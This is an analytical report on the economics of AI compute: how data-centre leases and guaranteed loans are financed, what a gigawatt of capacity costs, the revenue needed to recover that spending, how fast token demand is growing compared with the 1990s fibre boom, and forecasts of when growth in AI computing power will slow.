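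Leases let a company use a data centre without paying its full cost up front. Meta, for example, is investing 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of sites in Louisiana and Texas. Its partners will supply the other $32.8 billion, and Meta will rent the sites from 2028 and 2029. Such commitments can be large compared with a company's revenue. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases and to $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Together, these are about twice its yearly revenue.

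A company without Alphabet's finances can borrow if a stronger one guarantees the payments. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic obtained more than a gigawatt of TPUs this way. A company set up for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion from investors, buys the TPU racks, leases them to Anthropic for five years and uses the rent to repay the investors. If Anthropic stops paying, the racks can be sold or leased to someone else, and Broadcom covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

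The guarantee makes the loan cheaper. Investors in the largest guaranteed part receive 5.75% interest, while those in the unguaranteed $4.5 billion receive 8.5%. The second group is also repaid last, so the guarantee accounts for only part of the difference.

A similar arrangement pays for the buildings. Developers have borrowed $15.2 billion for five sites, which the data-centre company Fluidstack will rent and pass on to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

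Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier AI companies. Anthropic's revenue was below $9 billion a year when it announced the build-out, so the loans are good evidence that lenders will count on future growth. In its introduction to a discussion among executives at three companies that rent out AI chips, however, The Information argues that capital has become the main bottleneck. Both could be right, because a small cloud provider may not find a company like Google or Broadcom to guarantee its debts.

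Broadcom and its partners want to use this kind of financing on a much larger scale, for more than 20 gigawatts of chips by the end of 2028. At $34.5 billion per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost about $690 billion. Companies sold roughly $419 billion of AI-related dollar bonds in 2026 through mid-October, about 90% more than in all of 2025.

### What a gigawatt costs

The Anthropic loans also give a rough price for one gigawatt of capacity:

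| Part | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| TPU racks | $34.5 billion of debt for just over 1 GW | up to $34.5 billion |
| Buildings | $15.2 billion of debt ÷ 1.43 GW | $10.6 billion |
| On-site power plant, where needed | estimate by Holbrook and colleagues | $5 billion |
| Total | | about $50 billion |

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also said a gigawatt can cost up to $50 billion. The debt leaves out any money the owners put in, so the true cost could be higher. S&P Global (2026) gives a lower estimate of $25 billion to $30 billion, but it dates from September 2025 and covers a data centre meant for inference, which may use cheaper equipment.

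Power forecasts also depend on financing. SemiAnalysis's forecast implies about 337 gigawatts of new AI data centres between 2026 and 2030. At $50 billion per gigawatt, they would cost about $17 trillion.

The loan terms also allow an estimate of a gigawatt's yearly rent. A loan repaid in equal yearly instalments costs

yearly payment = loan × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where r is the interest rate and n is the number of years. The chip loans pay about 6% on average if US Treasury bonds yield 4%. For the buildings, the calculation uses 7.75%, the rate at the Lake Mariner site in New York, and that site's initial ten-year lease.

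| Cost | Assumptions | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| TPU racks | $34.5 billion over 5 years at 6% | $8.2 billion |
| Buildings | $10.6 billion over 10 years at 7.75% | $1.6 billion |
| Electricity | 1.25 GW with cooling, $60 per megawatt-hour | $0.7 billion |
| Total | | $10.5 billion |

This figure is close to a minimum, since it excludes staff, repairs and profit for the owner. Patel's figures imply that each additional gigawatt brings Anthropic about $15 billion a year in revenue. Rent of $10.5 billion would take 70% of that, before Anthropic paid for research or staff. Computing seems to take a similar share of Anthropic's actual revenue, roughly 60%. The company was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing in the third quarter, and Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had topped $65 billion by the end of July.

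### How much revenue does a year's spending need?

Servers wear out or fall behind, so their owners must recover the cost within a few years. Suppose that 65% of the $725 billion goes to servers and network equipment and 35% to buildings that last 20 years. Suppose also that these costs can take up half of revenue, with the rest going to electricity, staff, interest, tax and profit. Then:

revenue needed each year = 2 × (471 ÷ server life + 254 ÷ 20), in billions of dollars

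| Server life | Yearly cost of equipment and buildings | Revenue needed by all four | Without Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $170 billion | $340 billion | $276 billion |
| 4 years | $131 billion | $261 billion | $212 billion |
| 5 years | $107 billion | $214 billion | $174 billion |
| 6 years | $91 billion | $182 billion | $148 billion |

The companies would need this much extra revenue every year until the servers retire, just to support their 2026 purchases. If equipment and buildings could take up only 40% of revenue, every revenue figure would be a quarter higher. The last column excludes Meta because it earns its return mainly from advertising and has no large cloud business.

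The available revenue figures vary in quality:

| Business | Annualised revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | $184 billion | Q3 2026 results, unaudited |
| Microsoft Azure | $133 billion | Q3 2026 results, unaudited |
| Google Cloud | $123 billion | Q3 2026 results, unaudited |
| OpenAI | near $70 billion | Axios, unnamed sources, September 2026 |
| Anthropic | over $65 billion | Reuters, one source, July 2026 |

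Annualised revenue is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year, so none of these businesses has yet earned that much in twelve months. The rows also overlap, because OpenAI and Anthropic pay cloud companies for much of their computing. The cloud units sell many services that have little to do with AI, such as storage and databases.

Revenue growth is a better test than total revenue of whether the cloud companies can pay for their servers. AWS grew 39% over the year, Azure 48% and Google Cloud 103%. Together they sold $39 billion more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, or $157 billion more at an annual rate. To support their 2026 spending, the three companies need to add $148 billion in annual revenue if servers last six years, or $174 billion if they last five. Another $157 billion increase would therefore be enough for six-year servers but not for five-year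 ones. If each unit kept its percentage growth for another year, they would add about $262 billion, enough even if servers last only four years. The larger purchases planned for 2027 would need additional revenue beyond that.

Google Cloud's growth makes this comparison look better than it should, because part of that growth came from selling TPU systems to other companies. Those sales are one-time revenue, unlike the recurring revenue from renting out hardware.

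### How long does a chip earn money?

Alphabet spreads the cost of its servers over six years. The servers may run that long, but each new generation of chips lowers the rent that older chips can earn. If performance per dollar rises 49% a year and rental prices follow, a chip's hourly rent falls to 30% of its starting level after three years (1 ÷ 1.49^3) and 14% after five. A chip that works for six years would then earn 77% of its lifetime rent in the first three, while Alphabet would record only half of its cost, so profits would look too high at first and too low later.

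In a shortage, customers who can't get new chips will pay more for old ones. Owners can also move old chips from training to serving, as Google does. But where electricity is the limit, owners may want to replace working chips early, since newer ones can do more with the same power.

Better software and smaller models lower the cost of an answer on old chips as well as new ones. Only improvements in the chips themselves make the old ones less competitive. *AI Capex Arms Race* therefore overstates the danger when it argues that the rapidly falling cost of inference could make existing chips uneconomic to run before companies have fully depreciated them.

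Lenders seem to be more cautious than Alphabet is in its accounts, since payments from Anthropic's TPU lease have to repay most of the debt within five years. If the racks had to pay for themselves in three years, their yearly cost would rise from $8.2 billion to $12.9 billion. The total yearly cost of a gigawatt would then be $15.2 billion, slightly more than the revenue Patel expected from it.

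### Investors and sceptics

Investors who support the spending point to customers who want more capacity than the companies can build. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast as Amazon installed new capacity (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). He expects AWS to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Microsoft has $677 billion of contracted revenue that it has not yet recorded, about four times its planned capex for 2026. Google Cloud grew profitably, and its operating margin reached 36.2%.

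These figures are good evidence of demand from cloud customers, but some of those customers are spending investors' money or building data centres. Amazon's latest list of new AWS agreements includes OpenAI, Meta and Oracle (Amazon, 2026). If investors stopped funding AI companies, cloud providers would lose some of their revenue.

Sceptics argue that the final users of AI don't yet pay enough. *AI Capex Arms Race* reports that David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia calculated that the industry needed $600 billion of yearly revenue to justify its spending, when AI directly earned perhaps $50 billion to $100 billion. It adds that AI revenue covered only about 15% of AI capex. That ratio overstates the shortfall, because it compares one year's revenue with spending on equipment that should earn money for several years. The revenue figure is also out of date if the reports about OpenAI and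 Anthropic are correct, since those two alone would now earn about $135 billion a year.

A more serious objection is that extra customers may not make AI companies much more profitable. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that each new customer adds to computing costs, and that the companies must often buy capacity before they know how much they will need. Ordinary software costs very little to supply to one more user. Computing takes 60% to 70% of an AI company's revenue, which leaves little room for a price war or an overestimate of demand. Meta expects to make its Muse model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. That would help a great deal unless customers moved to costlier models in the meantime.

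The guarantees could also fail when lenders most need them. If demand for AI fell far enough for Anthropic to miss its rent, the resale value of its TPUs would probably fall too, and Broadcom and Google would have to pay just as their own chip sales weakened. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel, which had lent money to their customers, had the same problem after network operators built too much fibre.

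Investors can withdraw their support much faster than companies can cancel a data centre. The four largest spenders lost almost $900 billion of market value after the third-quarter results, according to Finance.ua. That is more than they plan to spend in all of 2026. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12% in a day. A company whose shares fall by 12% has to sell about 14% more of them to raise the same amount (1 ÷ 0.88).

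## Will demand keep growing fast enough to fill the capacity?

For now, AI companies can find users for almost all the capacity they build. Google processed about 6.7 times as many tokens in May 2026 as a year earlier, and it was still short of capacity in October. Whether demand can grow a thousandfold is much less certain. The number of users can't grow nearly that much, so most of the increase would have to come from agents that do far more work for each person.

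### Google's token counts

Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, gave monthly totals for all of Google's products: 9.7 trillion tokens in May 2024, roughly 480 trillion in May 2025 and over 3.2 quadrillion (3,200 trillion) in May 2026. The doubling time over the last of those years was

12 × log 2 ÷ log(3,200 ÷ 480) = 4.4 months

That is faster than the six months on Google's slide, but growth was uneven. VectorShift's summary of Alphabet's results gives two more totals, 980 trillion in July 2025 and over 1.3 quadrillion in October. The periods below run between announcements, so the shorter ones are approximate.

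| Period | Growth in monthly tokens | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to May 2025 | 49x | 2.1 months |
| May to July 2025 | 2.0x | about 2 months |
| July to October 2025 | 1.3x | 7.4 months |
| October 2025 to May 2026 | 2.5x | 5.4 months |

Much of the year's growth came in its first two months. From July 2025 to May 2026, Google's tokens doubled every 5.9 months, almost exactly the pace on the slide.

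Google's more recent figures cover tokens that developers and companies use directly through an API, which lets their own software call Google's models. The count was 7 billion a minute in Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025). It rose to 10 billion the next quarter and to more than 16 billion the quarter after that, according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). By October 2026 it was nearly 32 billion, Pichai told investors in remarks reprinted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026). API use therefore grew 4.6x in a year, doubling every five and a half months. But in May 2026 it was only about a quarter of Google's total, at 19 billion tokens a minute, or 850 trillion a month.

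Token counts are a poor measure of computation, because some tokens take far more of it than others. Epoch AI notes that the price per output token of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is 7.5 times that of Kimi K2.6. Part of the difference is profit. If OpenAI keeps half the price as its margin and Kimi's developer sells at cost, as Epoch AI guesses, a GPT-5.5 token still costs 3.75 times as much to produce. A company that moved its customers to smaller models could report rapid growth in tokens with little growth in computation.

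Reused context can inflate the count much more. Suppose an agent starts with 25,000 tokens of context and takes 20 steps, each adding 1,000 tokens for the next step to read. If the company counts the whole context at every step, it records 690,000 input tokens (20 steps × an average context of 34,500). The chips process only 44,000 of those as new text and take the rest from the cache. Google's monthly totals don't separate new text from reused text, so outsiders can't tell how much of the growth comes from reuse.

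### The Epoch AI comparison of demand and supply

In May 2026, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI compared the world's token supply with several rough measures of demand. They concluded that demand was growing about 10x a year and supply 3.4x. Stewart points out that the article gives their own views, not those of Epoch AI as a whole.

To estimate supply, they started with the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power. They assumed that all of these chips served Kimi K2.6, at 35 or more tokens a second for each user. Total computing power was growing 3.4x a year and total memory bandwidth 4.1x. The slower of the two eventually sets the limit, so they used 3.4x.

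Nobody measures worldwide demand, so Emberson and Sevilla used two kinds of substitute. The first was the number of tokens already being processed. Google's monthly total is equivalent to 1.2 billion tokens a second, and the research group Exponential View estimates 40 quadrillion a quarter for all providers, or about 5 billion a second. Emberson and Sevilla estimate that both are growing around 10x a year, although Google's own figures give only 6.7x.

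The second substitute was what programmers might use. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which comes to about 1 million output tokens a day each if there are 25 input tokens for every output token. Some Apple engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for 25 million output tokens a day from Kimi K2.6. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and about 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily:

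low estimate: 30 million × 0.47 × 1 million = 14 trillion output tokens a day

high estimate: 30 million × 0.47 × 25 million = 350 trillion output tokens a day

Those are roughly 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The chips could supply 20 billion tokens a second with short prompts, but only 500 million with the very long prompts that coding agents can need. Emberson and Sevilla therefore expect the shortage to be worst for those long prompts.

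The high estimate is implausible as a measure of current demand. At $300 a day for 250 working days a year, 14.1 million engineers would spend $1.06 trillion a year. That is about ten times the $105 billion in annualised revenue that Stewart gives for OpenAI and Anthropic together, and about eight times the $135 billion that higher press reports imply. Apple's figure is also a ceiling for some of its staff, and many engineers elsewhere earn less than $300 a day.

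Counting prompts as well as answers makes supply look ample:

| Tokens per prompt | Output tokens a second | Including prompts | Share needed for 5 billion tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion | 3% |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion | 3% |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 64.5 billion | 8% |

By this calculation, less than a tenth of one group of chips could have handled every token in the world, yet companies were already limiting use. Some of the chips were training models or not yet installed in a data center, and demand is concentrated in working hours. The most popular models may also be much larger than Kimi K2.6. The comparison is therefore better evidence about growth than about the size of any shortage.

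Even the growth rates aren't fully comparable, because the supply estimate assumes that everyone keeps using a model of the same size, while the token counts include a shift to more efficient models. If software and smaller models cut the computation per token threefold each year, the low end of the estimates for fixed ability, supply would grow about 3.4 × 3 = 10x a year and keep up with demand. A shortage would then mainly affect people who insist on the largest models. Emberson and Sevilla acknowledge that they left these efficiency gains out.

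### Signs of scarcity

AI companies' behaviour is stronger evidence of a shortage than the token estimates. In July 2026, Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google continued to be "supply constrained". Alphabet expects renting cloud capacity from other companies to reduce its profit margins in the near term, according to an October 2026 Reuters report in The Business Times. It would be unlikely to accept lower margins if it had spare machines of its own. In October, Google launched its Gemini 4 Argon model with limited capacity. Developers' use still grew three and a half times as fast in the first week as it had for Gemini 3, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*.

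*The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* reports that Anthropic changed its terms to discourage heavy use at peak hours, and that OpenAI passed up opportunities for lack of computing power and scrapped its video-generation model. Second Thoughts describes frequent outages at Anthropic and at least three occasions when attempts to free up capacity accidentally made Claude Code perform worse, in one case for more than a month.

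Google Cloud's backlog, the value of contracts it has signed but not yet fulfilled, grew 3.3x in nine months, from $155 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $514 billion in the second quarter of 2026. A backlog is weaker evidence of demand than a usage limit, because it also grows when customers sign longer contracts or reserve more than they need for fear of a shortage.

In February 2026 Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google's AI Studio for developers, guessed that the gap between supply and demand was growing by a single-digit percentage every day (PC Gamer, *'The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated' says Google AI Studio lead*, 2026). Even at 1% a day, the gap would grow 38-fold in a year (1.01^365), so growth at that rate can't last.

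### How price and rationing close the gap

People can't use more tokens than the chips produce. Suppose demand and capacity both start at 100 units, and demand at today's price grows 10x a year while capacity grows 3.4x. After a year, people want 1,000 units but companies can serve only 340, so actual use grows 3.4x however the companies handle the shortage. They can keep the price the same and turn away 66% of requests. Or, if demand falls in proportion as the price rises, they can charge 2.9 times as much (1,000 ÷ 340) to bring demand down to 340 units.

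Google's token counts include only the tokens it processed, so they leave out requests it refused and products it delayed. They also suggest that, unless Google had many idle machines in July 2025, its capacity to process tokens has since grown about as fast as the slide requires. We don't know how much of that growth came from moving users to models that are cheaper to run.

AI companies have rationed capacity mainly by limiting usage and adding expensive plans. For example, OpenAI kept its $20 ChatGPT subscription and introduced one at $200. The chip rental market is more open. An H100's rent normally falls as better chips come out, so a steady or rising rent means customers are competing for scarce capacity.

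Higher prices can also move chips to the companies that value them most. According to Epoch AI, the leading AI developers, even counting the labs at Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. They can therefore gain more of it for a while by outbidding others.

### Does cheaper service raise total spending?

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption, because people found so many new uses for cheaper power. The same can happen with AI if use rises by a larger factor than the price falls. Economists call this responsiveness the price elasticity of demand, e:

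growth in use = (fall in price)^e

growth in spending = (fall in price)^(e − 1)

Vahdat's cost condition implies service a thousand times cheaper. If Google passed on the whole saving, the response would depend heavily on e:

| Elasticity | Growth in use | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32x | falls to 3% |
| 0.75 | 178x | falls to 18% |
| 1 | 1,000x | none |
| 1.25 | 5,600x | rises 5.6x |

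Lower prices alone would therefore fill the capacity only if the elasticity were at least 1. Better models and new users would also add to demand, so a lower elasticity might be enough.

Nobody has measured this elasticity well for AI. Revenue has grown quickly while the price of a given level of ability has fallen about 13x a year, which is consistent with an elasticity above 1. But the models also improved over that time, and revenue may have grown because people were paying for better models rather than responding to lower prices.

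In May 2026 Pichai said that many companies had already overspent their token budgets for the year. He was promoting Gemini 3.5 Flash, a cheaper model, and claimed that large users could save more than $1 billion a year by moving 80% of their work to it. Spending on AI falls if they keep the savings, but Google needs more capacity if they spend the money on more tokens.

### Why agents use so much more

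A person can read only so many chatbot answers in a day. Someone who reads ten answers of 800 tokens each receives 8,000 tokens a day. An agent writing 35 tokens a second nonstop produces about 3 million (35 × 86,400), as many as 378 such people receive. It also rereads its context at every step, and one person can start several agents at once. Mark Lohmeyer of Google told Network World that agents could make up to 100 times as many requests to a model as other uses.

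Daily token use by Google's internal AI tools for developers grew sixfold in about two months, from half a trillion in March 2026 to more than 3 trillion in May, according to Pichai. But Google employees don't pay for their tokens, so use at other companies may not grow as quickly.

Demand also depends on whether there is enough useful work for agents. The AI chips shipped through 2027 could run up to 170 million agents based on frontier models, according to Stewart. If those agents ran day and night, they would work as many hours as about 720 million full-time employees. It is unclear whether customers will want that many agents. Customers would also have to check the results, and adding agents doesn't give people more time to do that.

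### What would have to grow 1,000x?

Total use is a product:

growth in tokens = growth in users × growth in tasks per user × growth in tokens per task

Google's Gemini app grew from 400 million to 900 million monthly users in the year to May 2026, while daily requests grew more than sevenfold. Requests per user therefore grew about 3.1x (7 ÷ 2.25). The app reached a billion users in October, so its user base can double only three more times before it includes everyone on Earth. For total use to grow a thousandfold, each person's use would still have to grow 125x.

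The next table gives four invented scenarios for growth over five years. The first uses the fourfold growth in average prompts that Nvidia cited, and the second uses Nvidia's estimate that an agentic request takes 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chat.

| Scenario | Users | Tasks per user | Tokens per task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More chat | 4x | 3x | 4x | 48x |
| Agents for some tasks | 4x | 5x | 15x | 300x |
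| Agents for most tasks | 4x | 10x | 25x | 1,000x |
| Agents, but no new users | 1x | 20x | 50x | 1,000x |

Chat alone falls far short of a thousandfold increase in demand. Google processed about 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month shortly before Vahdat's presentation, so a thousand times as many would be 1.3 quintillion. In 2026, the average Meta employee used 706 million tokens a month (60 trillion ÷ 85,000). At that rate, Google would need 1.8 billion users to reach 1.3 quintillion.

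Demand could conceivably double every six months if agents become part of most office work and run automatically inside search engines and phones. But people would have to change how they work very quickly, and Google would have to win those users from its competitors. Growth of 50x to 300x, which means doubling every seven to eleven months, seems easier to justify from present habits.

### When internet traffic "doubled every 100 days"

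Telecoms companies made a similar bet on demand in the late 1990s. Executives at UUNET, a WorldCom subsidiary that ran one of the largest internet networks, claimed that internet traffic was doubling about every 100 days. The US Department of Commerce repeated the figure in *The Emerging Digital Economy* (1998). At that rate, traffic would grow about 12.5x a year (2^(365/100)).

In *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998), Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs checked the claim by combining published traffic figures with estimates of the capacity of the main network lines and how heavily companies used them. They found that traffic was roughly doubling each year. The faster rate had been about right in 1995 and 1996, when the web was spreading, but it didn't last.

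Odlyzko later estimated that the main US networks carried about 16 terabytes a month at the end of 1994, 1,500 at the end of 1996 and 80,000 to 140,000 at the end of 2002. By these estimates, traffic doubled every 112 days in the first two years and about every twelve months in the next six. If it had doubled every 100 days, roughly the early pace, from the end of 1996 to the end of 2002, it would have grown almost 4 million times instead of 53 to 93 times.

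Many companies laid fibre across the same routes, each expecting to win part of this traffic. New equipment also let each fibre carry many times more data by sending several colours of light through it. By September 2002 companies were using only 2.7% of installed fibre, according to an estimate by the research firm TeleGeography in *The Wall Street Journal*. WorldCom had filed for bankruptcy two months earlier. Cheap finance and too many competitors would have led to some overbuilding even without the false growth rate.

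The evidence for AI demand has some of the same weaknesses. Most of the figures come from companies that sell AI or need investors to fund it, and an early surge can make long-run growth look faster than it is. Google's token volume, for example, grew 49x in the year to May 2025 and 6.7x in the following year. Software can also multiply the output of chips that companies have already installed, much as better equipment did for fibre. And nobody has measured AI use across companies in a consistent unit, as Coffman and Odlyzko did for internet traffic.

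The main difference is that most of the fibre was unused, while AI companies are limiting their customers' use. Chip and memory shortages also make it harder to overbuild, because companies can't buy more chips than the factories can make. But an AI glut would destroy value faster, because an AI chip loses much of its earning power within a few years, while fibre can lie in the ground for decades until traffic catches up.

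Coffman and Odlyzko found that demand was doubling every year, which is extremely fast for any industry. The telecoms companies failed because they had built for even faster growth. If AI capacity doubles every six months and demand doubles every twelve, then after three years capacity will be 64 times today's level and demand only 8 times, leaving seven-eighths of the machines idle. Companies would notice and cancel orders long before that, but the buildings, power plants and chips they had already committed to would keep coming online for a year or two.

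## When do forecasters expect growth to slow, and what would that change?

Most forecasts have the world's AI computing power doubling every nine to twelve months for the next few years, and none has it doubling every six. The more detailed ones expect growth to slow after about 2027, mainly because chip factories can't expand fast enough. Forecasters have predicted the end of AI's fastest growth several times since 2018, and enough time has passed to test the early predictions.

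### A growth rate that didn't last

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is 11.5x a year (2^(12/3.4)). It grew 300,000x in total between the image-recognition program AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go. Doubling every two years, the usual pace for chips, would have produced only a 7x increase.

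Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how soon this would become unaffordable. The largest experiment was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of computation fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment was therefore rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey started from a rough $10 million for AlphaGo Zero and set the limit at $200 billion, or 1% of US output, about the share that the Manhattan Project took. That is 4.3 tenfold increases:

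4.3 × 1.1 to 1.4 years = about 5 to 6 years

A private company with $20 billion to spend would reach its limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years. Even much cheaper specialised chips would extend the trend to only about ten years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI was more confident, and told a US House committee that he expected five more years of growth at that pace with existing hardware technology.

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, repeated the exercise with Google's cloud prices. If the trend continued, training the largest model would cost more than annual US GDP by June 2026. If performance per dollar doubled every two years, that date would move only to May 2027. By the end of 2025, a single model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. The slowdown seemed to have started, since GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend predicted for 2020.

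The critics were right that training compute would not keep doubling every 3.4 months. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. It has increased about 10,000x in total, whereas doubling every 3.4 months would have increased it about 1,200,000x over the same period.

But 5x a year is still extremely fast. Lohn and Musser expected AI research to rely less on adding compute and more on better algorithms and specialised applications. Instead, companies raised their spending on training runs far beyond what anyone had paid for one in 2022. Calculating costs can show that a growth rate can't last, but not how fast growth will be afterwards.

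Market forecasters have also predicted a slowdown too early. Omdia, a research firm, once expected sales of AI data-centre chips to reach $151 billion in 2029, with much slower growth after 2026. In August 2025, it expected sales of $207 billion in 2025. It raised its forecast to $286 billion for 2030 and again thought growth was probably peaking. If Alphabet's split of spending is typical, the four largest cloud companies will spend about $471 billion on servers and networks in 2026, so chip sales have probably already passed the 2030 figure.

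CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* used past technology booms to set out scenarios in which fast growth lasts two years, five years, or eight or more. In the most aggressive scenario, cumulative capital spending reaches $2.35 trillion by 2030. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will have spent almost half that much in 2025 and 2026 ($410 billion + $725 billion), although some of their spending is unrelated to generative AI.

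### Chips, construction time and money

The best-documented forecast of the world total comes from AI 2027, a scenario by a group called the AI Futures Project. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, expected the stock of AI chips to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. He multiplied growth in chip production by growth in chip efficiency:

1.65 × 1.35 = 2.2x a year

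Dean expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory to hold back chip production until 2027. After that, a wafer shortage would slow its growth to about 1.25x a year. If efficiency kept improving 1.35x a year, the computing power added each year would grow about 1.7x (1.25 × 1.35), doubling every 16 months.

His forecast for chips has been close so far. He expected 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million. His electricity forecast was much less accurate. He expected 15 gigawatts (GW) for AI data centres by then, but Epoch AI later estimated 29.6 GW.

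Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2026 scenario about Europe's place in AI, projects that AI data centres will grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to 373 GW in 2031. Yearly growth falls from a historical 3.4x to 2.2x now and 1.25x in 2031, mainly because extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines are in short supply. Half of the world's machines could make enough chips for 390 to 430 GW between 2026 and 2031, so the forecast leaves machine capacity for other products. The forecast draws on forthcoming work by the same group.

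The final 1.25x seems to be growth in gigawatts, because an early draft of Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives 300 GW for 2030, and 373 ÷ 300 = 1.24. If performance per watt still improves 1.34x a year, computing power will grow about 1.7x in 2031, which is a doubling every 16 months. That matches the rate from Dean's figures, but the two forecasts share a source, so the agreement isn't independent evidence.

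In mid-2026, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported a faster forecast in *The New York Times*, based on Epoch AI's data. They wrote that the world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips and was on course to have 200 million by the end of 2028. The number of physical chips is smaller. Tenfold growth is 3.32 doublings, so over 30 months the stock would double about every nine months. The starting figure looks low, since Epoch AI had already counted 20 million sold by the end of 2025, but the two figures would fit if chips take about six months to go from sale to use.

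Construction time could slow growth even if the factories keep up. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) argues that investors will fund AI in stages, waiting to see returns from each stage before paying for the next. Each stage takes longer than the last. A company can rent chips almost immediately but needs one to two years to build a data centre, and chipmakers need four to five years to build an advanced factory.

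On this argument, each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between the plan and the finished product. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2x a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to about 2035. The size of the delay is uncertain, as the article elsewhere suggests eight months or even four for each tenfold increase. OpenAI hasn't slowed down yet. Epoch AI reports that Brockman expected the company to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

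Funding is a later and stricter limit on growth. According to projections in *Slowdown After 2028*, a leading training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, and the second figure is impossible unless AI becomes much more capable first. The computing power of these systems grows 3.55x a year while funding rises, but would grow only 1.4x a year, through better chips, once funding stops rising. Another 2,000x increase, like the one expected from 2022 to 2028, would then take 22 years.

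OpenAI and Anthropic can postpone this limit by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In an illustration by Epoch AI, they start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. Their share reaches 40% in about two and a half years and about 80% within five. To keep quadrupling after that, they would need the whole industry's compute to quadruple each year, with AI capital spending rising 4 ÷ 1.49 = 2.7x a year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

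Epoch AI has also published more optimistic work. Its 2024 report, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, judged that data-centre campuses of 1 to 5 GW were likely to be possible by 2030. Its successor, *AI in 2030*, argues that training and serving compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can all keep growing exponentially until then. These reports mostly examine whether growth is feasible, which is an easier test than whether investors will pay for it.

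S&P Global forecast in May 2026 that annual spending on serving infrastructure would rise from $101 billion in 2025 to $532 billion in 2030. It expected spending on infrastructure for training and fine-tuning to rise from $127 billion to $336 billion over the same period, and to fall behind spending on serving in 2027.

The table shows these forecasts as doubling times for computing power. For forecasts in gigawatts or dollars, the conversion assumes that performance per watt improves 1.34x a year and performance per dollar 1.49x.

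| Forecast | What grows | Growth per year | Doubling time | First limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, April 2025 | World stock, to 2027 | 2.25x | 10 months | Packaging and memory, then wafers |
| Satariano and colleagues, mid-2026 | World stock, to 2028 | 2.5x | 9 months | None built in |
| Europe 2031, 2026 | World data-centre power, to 2031 | 1.5x on average | 12 months, slowing to 16 | Lithography |
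| S&P Global, May 2026 | Spending on serving, to 2030 | 1.39x | 11 months | Not given |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Value of OpenAI's compute, to 2035 | 1.5x on average | 10 months | Lead times |
| *Slowdown After 2028* | Leading training system | 3.55x, then 1.4x | 7 months, then 25 | Money |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | Frontier training compute, if the trend holds | 5x | 5.2 months | None before 2030 |

The philosopher Toby Ord also expects a slowdown, but in how much added compute improves AI, whatever happens to the number of chips. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, he predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Developers have recently gained a lot from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks that a computer can mark. Ord thinks they can increase the compute for this about tenfold before it matches the first stage of training, and perhaps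 tenfold again. After that, further gains would cost much more. He gives no growth rate, so his forecast can't be converted into a doubling time.

### When training and serving need the same chips

A developer divides its chips between training new models, running experiments and serving customers. If its total compute grows more slowly than its training compute, training takes a larger share each year. In the hypothetical example below, total compute doubles every year, while training compute starts at a tenth of the total and grows 5x a year.

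| Year | Total compute | Training | Left for experiments and serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 1 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| 2 | 400 | 250 | 150 |
| 3 | 800 | 1,250 | Impossible |

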